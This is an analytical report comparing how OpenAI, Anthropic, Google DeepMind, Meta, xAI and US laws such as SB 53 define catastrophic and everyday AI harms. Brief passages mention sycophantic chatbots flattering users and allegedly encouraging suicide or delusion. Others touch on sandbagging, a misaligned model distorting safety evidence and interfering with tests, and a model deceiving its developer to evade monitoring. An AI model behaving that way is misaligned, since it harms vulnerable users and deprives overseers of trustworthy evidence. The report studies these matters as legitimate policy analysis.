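OpenAI may well have internal limits, and its managers can delay a model for any reason. But while outsiders can hold the company to its High threshold, however loosely worded, they have no comparable threshold for a self-harm test.

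### How persuasion left the framework

Persuasion was originally subject to the stricter rules, as one of four risk categories in the beta version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as medium risk for persuasion, meaning that its writing was about as persuasive as ordinary human writing. OpenAI could release the model with that rating, but not if the rating had been high even after safeguards.

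OpenAI removed the persuasion category in Version 2 of the framework, in April 2025. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which of the five criteria they fail. The same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests that severity was the main reason.

Severity may best explain why persuasion failed OpenAI's criteria, because the framework counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A foreign government could use a chatbot to swing a national election without directly causing any of these, and the framework doesn't count damage to a democracy as harm, however many people it affects. OpenAI had already shown that it could measure persuasion in some form, and a campaign that holds a separate conversation with every voter would be new in scale and cost. It is harder to say whether persuasion is instantaneous or irremediable,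 since opinions change slowly but nobody can easily rerun an election.

OpenAI could have kept persuasion in the framework as a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons, even though persuasion failed the criteria. It would then have had to keep developing threat models and tests for persuasion. The beta version of the framework had a critical level for persuasion, so it would be surprising if OpenAI removed the category because it thought persuasion couldn't contribute to severe harm at all.

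In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that some experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others objected to the removal of persuasion as a category. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was happy to see an update but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

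Persuasion returned as a risk category in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and the EU's code of practice for the most capable models has a category with the same name, so the law probably explains the return better than a change of mind at OpenAI.

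Harmful manipulation, the new category, has no capability tiers and is much less detailed than the other three. For cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability each, with examples, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the subject is new as a systemic risk, and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess it.

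The term may be new in regulation, but OpenAI had published four levels of persuasion more than two years earlier. Those levels described how convincing a model was in general, not how useful it would be in a coordinated campaign, but they would have been a starting point. Under the compliance document, OpenAI must not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it hasn't said what level of manipulation would be unacceptable.

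### Can OpenAI deal with persuasion after release?

OpenAI argues that many persuasion risks need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It has supported state laws on labelling AI-generated content and helps run C2PA, an industry group that develops a standard for recording where a picture or video came from. It also investigates influence operations that use its products. In the compliance document, it says that monitoring after release may work better against them than testing a model beforehand.

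The argument is strongest for coordinated campaigns. A request to ChatGPT for a moving paragraph about immigration looks the same whether it comes from a student or a propaganda office with 5,000 false accounts. Nobody can tell the two apart by testing the model, but an investigator who sees thousands of similar requests from linked accounts sometimes can. Much of the harm also depends on whether social media companies let the false accounts spread the text.

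Monitoring is weaker when the harm comes from a chatbot persuading its user. A chatbot can talk someone into a bad decision without any false accounts or coordinated posts, so there may be nothing unusual to flag. In December 2025, 42 American attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies about "sycophantic" chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them too readily. The attorneys general wanted stronger safeguards and more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

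Experiments can also measure how persuasive a model is. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters more for classification because it measures action, and people can agree with an argument without acting on it.

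These results go well beyond the beta's medium level but don't clearly reach its high level, which required the ability to change opinion across a country. An experiment on donations can't show that a campaign would work on millions of people who also hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns. Still, under the beta, OpenAI would have had to consider seriously how to rate a model this persuasive before releasing it. Version 2 doesn't require a persuasion rating.

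Testing and monitoring also work well together. OpenAI could measure a new model's persuasiveness before release and use the score to decide how closely to watch for influence operations. Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, so at least one competitor considers such a test workable. OpenAI has good reasons to use remedies outside the model, but they don't justify dropping the measurement.

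### 1.2 million people a week

OpenAI has published more detailed evidence about mental health than about any other everyday harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates how many people talk to ChatGPT while in distress. The second column shows them as a share of the users active in a given week. The third converts that share into a number of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users, as the technology news site The Decoder did.

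| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers don't add up to a total.

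The first row is the most likely to confuse readers. It counts people who were in distress while they used ChatGPT, and most of them may have been in distress before they opened it. The figure is therefore closer to the number of people a bad reply could hurt than the number one did hurt. It would include someone who described suicidal plans, received a good answer and called a helpline, but not someone whom ChatGPT harmed but who showed no explicit sign of suicidal intent.

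To estimate harm from exposure, researchers would need to know how often the model replies badly to people in this group and how often a bad reply changes what happens next. OpenAI hasn't published the first rate for ordinary use. The second would be very hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without ChatGPT. Researchers could compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, but people who confide in a chatbot may differ in other ways, such as having fewer friends to talk to.

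Even the count of people in distress is uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the false flags alone would number almost 800,000 a week, about two thirds of the estimate. OpenAI calls the numbers its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially.

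The yearly total lies somewhere between 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, and over 60 million (52 times the weekly figure), if everyone were new each week. OpenAI hasn't said where in that range it falls.

### What the new tests measured

OpenAI published the estimate together with an account of how it had improved ChatGPT. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies and advising on policy. The company's baseline tests already covered self-harm, and for future models it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide.

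OpenAI estimated that the October update reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent in real use. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. A 65 percent reduction could be a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer.

The clinicians' own ratings showed a smaller improvement, with the new model giving 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so even a perfect score from an automated grader would reflect one of several expert views of good care. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, which makes a high score somewhat easier to get.

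The table shows how the text model and the later voice models scored on the new tests. "Old voice" is the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's previous voice feature. Each pair of columns uses a different set of prompts, so scores are comparable only within a pair.

| Subject | Text, August 2025 | Text, October 2025 | Old voice, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Old voice, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
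|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm (for text, intent only) | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The August model scored very low on mental health and emotional reliance, partly because OpenAI chose prompts that its models had handled badly. But OpenAI didn't have either test when it released the model, and ran them only afterwards. ChatGPT's default model was therefore in use for about seven weeks before anyone could have known how badly it would score. By contrast, OpenAI has to develop the tests for a Tracked Category before release.

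GPT-Live-1 improved on most subjects but did worse on emotional reliance when OpenAI used prompts from real conversations. Its score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, meaning the share of unsafe replies rose from 12 to 18 percent. On synthetic prompts that OpenAI generated from its policies, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91.

A decline on the real prompts is more worrying. OpenAI explains that these prompts often include longer histories and more ambiguous situations, and that failures on them can be subtler and less severe. Emotional reliance tends to develop in such conversations. The prompts should also have favoured the new model, since OpenAI again built the set around cases that the old model handled imperfectly.

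OpenAI says that the decline isn't statistically significant, so chance could explain it. That may be right, but the card doesn't give the number of prompts. With 100 prompts for each model, a gap of six points could easily be luck, while with 1,000 it would almost certainly be real. If the test was small, a non-significant result is weak reassurance about a product with so many users. OpenAI released both this model and GPT-Live-1 mini, a smaller model for free users that scored 0.78 on the same test, the same as its predecessor.

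### The lawsuits

Families have begun asking courts to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to particular deaths, which OpenAI's estimate can't show. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on this.

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a California court is handling twelve suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. One of those who died was Adam Raine, 16, whose parents claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies this and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, says that any part ChatGPT played resulted from his misuse of it.

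Other suits concern violence against third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had supported his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue. The judge decided whether the case could run alongside a separate suit over his mother's death, not who was responsible.

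Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect children, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) report. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

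The states want OpenAI to change how ChatGPT talks to young people. They also want a restriction on developing AI that can improve itself, unless OpenAI can ensure that such AI shares human values. Self-improvement is one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories and harm to teenagers isn't, but the states treat both as evidence of the company's attitude to safety.

OpenAI has raised several defences that could decide cases before anyone examines the cause of a death:

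- **ChatGPT isn't a product.** Liability for defective products doesn't traditionally apply to services. OpenAI made this argument in October about a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In a case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, the court did treat the chatbot as a product, because the claims concerned its design.
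- **It has no therapist's duty to warn.** OpenAI told the court hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases in November that the law shouldn't hold it to the standard for psychotherapists, who have to report credible threats, as Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports.

The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) adds two unsettled questions: whether the American law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts covers chatbots, and whether the constitutional right to free speech protects their output. If OpenAI wins on any of these points, the courts may never decide whether its model contributed to a death.

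But the suits are already producing evidence. On 3 December a federal judge in California refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, except for weapon-making instructions and one person's name. She ordered the parties to file the complaints without most of their redactions by 8 December. Such chat logs can show how a model behaved with one person over many weeks, which no baseline score does.

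### Would these deaths meet the five criteria?

Deaths are the gravest harm that anyone blames on ordinary use of ChatGPT, so they are a good test of what the Preparedness Framework covers. Whether it covers them depends on whether one counts them separately or together.

| Criterion | Each death separately | All deaths in a year together |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path to one death, but not to severe harm | A path exists if the total could reach thousands |
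| Measurable | Partly: tests find bad replies, not their effects | The same |
| Severe | No | Only if the total reaches thousands |
| Net new | Probably | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Doubtful, since OpenAI can change the model as cases appear |

Three of the criteria, plausibility, measurability and novelty, do little to decide whether these harms qualify. The plaintiffs describe a plausible path from a chatbot's replies to a death, but they haven't proved one. OpenAI's tests measure the replies, which are only a proxy for harm, but its automated biology tests also measure only a proxy. Websites that encourage suicide existed long before 2021, though a companion that answers hundreds of millions of people at any hour is new since then.

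The result depends on severity and irremediability, which are hard to meet together here. A single death is irreversible but thousands of times too small for the bar. A large enough total would be severe enough, but it would accumulate over months, and OpenAI could respond to the first cases by changing the model, as it did in October 2025. The wording of the criterion also allows the reading that thousands of deaths are irremediable however slowly they happen, but as with the ten million frauds, a slow harm leaves some time to respond.

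The number of deaths on record is also far below the bar. The attorneys general cited at least six deaths allegedly connected with chatbots from various companies, and the number of lawsuits has since grown to dozens, though not all of them are about deaths. The true number of deaths could be higher, because families may never see the conversations. If 1.2 million different people showed signs of suicidal intent in a year, ChatGPT would have to contribute to the death of one in 600 of them to reach 2,000 deaths. If the group changed from week to week, the yearly total would be larger and a smaller fraction would be enough. Neither the lawsuits nor OpenAI's estimate shows whether the real fraction is close to that.

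A lower bar wouldn't change the result by itself. The Frontier Governance Framework's numerical test requires only a little more than 50 deaths, but they must all come from a single incident. Deaths that happened separately, each after a different conversation, would not meet it no matter how many there were.

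## How do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers draw the line?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also put the most serious risks in a frontier safety framework and leave most everyday harms to other documents. All four worry about people using AI to cause mass harm. They differ on whether cyberattacks and manipulation belong in the framework, and few define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage. The same model could therefore face strict rules at one company but fall outside another's framework.

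### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy covers "catastrophic risk", meaning the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and sets no general numerical threshold for it.

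A numerical threshold would help with intermediate cases, though it isn't needed to tell a pandemic that kills millions from a fraud that costs one family $19,000. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it had destabilised global systems.

In practice, Anthropic relies on four capability thresholds.

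| Threshold | What AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Keep its current protections or better ones, including filters on dangerous requests and a continuing search for jailbreaks |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
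| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and do ambitious security research |

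Only the threshold for new weapons specifies an amount of harm. It covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. By official counts, COVID-19 has killed about seven million people, roughly 3,500 times the 2,000 deaths that could qualify as severe harm at OpenAI. The two companies' thresholds are closer than this suggests, because OpenAI's Critical level for biology also covers new agents that the company thinks could kill millions.

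Cyberattacks aren't among the four thresholds. Anthropic explains that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles legal requirements in other documents. The main one is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for the Californian law SB 53. When Anthropic introduced it in December 2025, the framework covered cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control and CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also lists harmful manipulation.

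Anthropic therefore works with two meanings of catastrophe. An analysis for the California State Assembly summarises the law's threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would exceed that threshold but would hardly destabilise global systems.

The second document matters because cyber capabilities have already changed how Anthropic releases models. In 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners who would use it for defensive cybersecurity. The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this limit, and someone who read only that policy would have missed the risk that mattered most for the release. The model's system card reported tests under both frameworks, along with separate tests of its cyber skills.

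### What Anthropic has to do at a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) commits the company to less than it used to. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its competitors do, but won't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

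Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ most clearly from its own commitments on new biological weapons. It recommends that developers show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal a model or reliably get around its safeguards. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already has. A company could keep that promise without being able to show what Anthropic recommends.

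Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but any developer can make it and honestly believe that it is the careful one. Publishing both lists lets outsiders compare what Anthropic does with what it thinks safety would require.

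The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
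- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.

Neither condition covers the case that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which one rival is careless. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies.

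Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve the risk report. OpenAI's framework has a comparable clause about careless rivals but doesn't require the board's approval to use it.

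### When AI speeds up AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of the threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic has since revised the threshold's definition twice.

Under the current definition, doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a baseline year, a ninefold improvement overall. A developer would therefore have to achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a single year. AI must also plausibly account for much of the acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

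The last condition can exclude a large effect of AI. Suppose AI tools doubled the speed of research, but a chip shortage cancelled out the gain. The pace of progress would stay the same, and Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed, because it is looking for the start of runaway self-improvement.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on acceleration it expects but hasn't yet observed.

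Acting on a forecast is sensible when the evidence arrives late, and test scores show faster progress only months after the research that produced it. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

METR had already examined an earlier estimate, using a private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't yet crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic might have crossed it by mid-July, but agrees that catastrophic risk from models at the time was low.

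A factor of 1.97 is no safer in practice than one of 2. Anthropic uses the threshold mainly to decide when to begin stricter monitoring, and beginning slightly early does little harm.

### How Anthropic handles everyday harms

Anthropic describes its approach to a wider range of harms in *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (April 2025). It considers five kinds of effect: physical effects, psychological effects, economic effects, societal effects, and effects on individual autonomy, including people's freedom to make their own decisions.

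These harms can overlap, as they do in the voice-cloning fraud. The father loses $19,000, an economic harm, and may feel ashamed or afraid for months, a psychological one. The criminal has also manipulated his decision. If such calls become common, people may stop trusting their own relatives' voices, which harms society more widely.

These categories, like the subject labels in the MIT repository, don't show how large a harm is, so Anthropic considers size separately. Plushcap's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*, a summary of Anthropic's account, lists likelihood, scale, the people affected and duration among the factors. These are closer to the usual elements of risk than most of the capability thresholds are, and they let Anthropic consider how widespread a harm is even when no single case is severe.

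The factors don't produce a decision by themselves. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* calls the approach the Unified Harm Framework and describes it as a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system. The framework helps staff write the Usage Policy, which sets out how people may use Claude, but it includes no score at which Anthropic would have to withhold a model. OpenAI's baseline tests have the same weakness, although they produce scores that outsiders can compare.

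Anthropic can enforce its Usage Policy without such a score because the policy applies to particular uses. A revision took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the revision clarified the rules on deception, weapons and surveillance. The policy now requires that high-risk uses in health, law and finance involve a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations.

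A model can be subject to both systems because the Responsible Scaling Policy concerns what it can do and whether its safeguards as a whole are adequate, while the Usage Policy concerns what someone does with it. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 system card and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The model had therefore crossed the first threshold but not the second.

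That judgement determines which protections the model needs for every user. Under the Usage Policy, a clinic that lets the model choose a patient's dose needs a doctor to review the choice, regardless of how much the model could help terrorists. Both the Usage Policy and the Responsible Scaling Policy apply to a request for help with a pathogen, because the first restricts weapons work and the second requires filters against such requests.

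### Google DeepMind's critical levels

The stated aim of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is to address "severe risks" from the high-impact capabilities of frontier models. Its overview doesn't quantify "severe". The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the developer adds safeguards. They cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment.

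The Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed how companies had chosen their risks and found that Google DeepMind attributed its choice to "early research" into which areas were most likely to cause severe harm. It found no formal method behind the list. Google DeepMind has not published a numerical bar either, so outsiders have less basis for arguing that its framework should include another risk.

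Google DeepMind added its level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. AI News' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* reports that the level applies to models that could "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts.

Google DeepMind's definition covers only manipulation that is systematic and has high stakes. Talking one person into buying a more expensive phone wouldn't meet the stakes requirement, and persuading one voter by luck wouldn't be systematic. But the definition doesn't require false accounts or a coordinated campaign, so a chatbot that could reliably talk its own users into dangerous decisions might qualify. OpenAI's compliance framework, by contrast, concentrates on coordinated campaigns. Google DeepMind's threshold therefore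 comes closer to the everyday harms in the lawsuits against OpenAI, although it still covers only unusually powerful manipulation.

Google DeepMind (2025) said the September revision was meant to address risks in proportion to their severity, and that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. SiliconANGLE (2025) interpreted this as a way to separate routine operational concerns from the most serious threats.

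Routine concerns fall under Google's other safety practices and its AI Principles, a statement of how the company intends to develop AI. Google DeepMind also says it applies safeguards as part of normal development, before a model reaches any critical level. A model that gives poor medical advice but has no dangerous capabilities would therefore still go through safety work. But the AI Principles are too general for an outsider to work out how much poor advice would be too much.

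ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, reports that for the critical levels, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before broad deployment. This is stricter in form than a promise to maintain existing safeguards, because someone has to make the safety case and someone else has to accept it, although both work for Google.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, alongside the Critical Capability Levels. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these and a higher security standard, but argues that the new governance section lacks detail and that the company relies too much on internal judgement. OpenAI's framework also relies too much on internal judgement.

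### Meta, xAI and other developers

Meta starts from outcomes. According to the Future of Life Institute, in the first version of its framework Meta defined a catastrophic outcome, worked out which chains of events could produce it, and looked for scenarios that would be enough to cause it. A model becomes a concern if it gives someone significant help along one of those chains.

This method makes it easier to explain why a risk is on the list, because every capability has to lead to a named disaster, but it tends to miss disasters that nobody has described yet. The first version of Meta's framework treated cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as the most urgent areas. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), adds loss of control. It covers capabilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes", and Meta addresses other kinds of harm elsewhere.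 Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the framework alongside protections for users and a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took its definition partly from the law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, covered malicious use and loss of control. It included catastrophic risk as California defines it, but also other significant risks. xAI therefore put in one document what Anthropic divides between two.

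The June 2026 version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* particularly emphasizes malicious use and ways of getting around safeguards, such as jailbreaks. xAI reasons that it can't anticipate everything the public might do with a model. That is a good reason to protect the safeguards, but a jailbreak is a method that can lead to harms of very different severity. The same jailbreak might help a student write an insulting poem or help a terrorist grow a virus.

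Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sorts by a model's capability as well as by risk, and leaves less capable models to the company's broader governance programme. This saves effort, since a weak model is unlikely to help with a biological weapon, but the broader programme must still deal well with harms that weak models can cause, such as unfairly rejecting job applicants. In a March 2025 comparison, METR (2025) found that Nvidia and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophes. This suits companies whose customers build products for hospitals or banks, where the most likely harms depend on the setting.

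These differences remain despite the Frontier Model Forum's consensus on CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks, because two companies can both list cyber threats and still disagree about which attacks are serious enough to count, or which document should cover them.

### Where developers place the same risk differently

| Developer | Gravest harm, with any number | Subjects in the main framework | Where it handles everyday harms |
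|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Model Spec, usage policies, baseline safety evaluations |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk in its plain meaning, with COVID-19 as the measure for new weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Usage Policy, informed by the Unified Harm Framework |
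| Google DeepMind | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | AI Principles and Google's other safety practices |
| Meta | Severe, large-scale outcomes | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Separate work, including protections for users |
| xAI | Significant risks, including (in December 2025) California's threshold of about 50 deaths or $1 billion | Malicious use and getting around safeguards | The framework isn't limited to catastrophes |

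**Cyberattacks** are covered by the main frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but Anthropic assesses them under its compliance framework. Anthropic says it reserves its main policy for the risks it considers most central. That choice is harder to defend now that cyber risk has been serious enough to restrict the release of Mythos Preview.

Developers disagree most about manipulation. Google DeepMind sets a critical level for it because a sufficiently manipulative model could do severe harm in high-stakes settings. OpenAI argues that society has to deal with much of the problem outside the model. Anthropic covers it in its compliance framework, and Meta's three areas don't include it. The companies disagree mainly over whether changing someone's beliefs can count as a catastrophe before anyone dies or loses money, and whether testing a model is a useful way to prevent manipulation.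 None of them bases its position on a claim that manipulation affects few people.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about whether **misalignment** is ready for a threshold. OpenAI keeps related abilities, such as sandbagging, in its Research Categories, while Anthropic already has a threshold for misaligned systems. Anthropic argues that the danger may appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and distort the evidence about their safety. If so, waiting for reliable tests before setting a threshold would be risky, because the model might interfere with them.

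Developers differ on **nuclear weapons** largely in their method. OpenAI doesn't track the risk because it can't fully study it. Anthropic has no nuclear threshold in its main policy either, but it assesses the risk in its compliance framework. Google DeepMind includes nuclear weapons among CBRN threats. Companies that include the risk have to accept weaker evidence about it.

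## How do laws draw the line?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Few developers specify how many people a catastrophe has to hurt. The European Union's AI Act has no such threshold. It has one set of rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Under both the European and American laws, how a harm comes about matters as well as its size, so a very large harm can fall outside the rules for catastrophes.

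### California's bar

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy from an archive of AI laws, the harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
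- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold. A gas attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet it, while the anthrax letters of 2001, with 22 victims, would not. Property damage includes damage to intangible property, but not a fall in a company's share price.

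This bar is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's minimum of 2,000 victims is about 40 times California's, and its economic minimum is 200 times California's. California's thresholds work out to about $20 million per victim, a fifth of OpenAI's figure, so the Californian law gives financial losses more weight relative to victims.

The list of incidents narrows the definition considerably. It seems to exclude a cyberattack that a hacker directs himself using malware written by a model, even if the attack shuts down a power grid and kills hundreds of people. It also seems to exclude industrial accidents. If a model running a chemical plant mistakenly released as much gas as escaped at Bhopal, thousands could die even though the model hadn't helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control.

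The statute also excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government and from information that is already public in much the same form. It covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, but gives no probability at which a risk becomes material.

### What California requires

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

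The legal bar determines which outcomes a company has to consider, but developers choose their own thresholds for when a model is too capable to release.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains this approach as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. A low threshold suits that purpose because describing how to prevent an attack with 51 victims is a much smaller burden on a company than halting development.

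The law sets an even lower bar for reporting. Losing control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, is a "critical safety incident" if it causes even one death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, even if no one is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

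These reports could supply some of the missing evidence about near misses, but they won't cover most everyday harm, because a death after a chatbot's bad advice normally involves neither stolen weights nor loss of control. Ziosi also thinks California needs to do more to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

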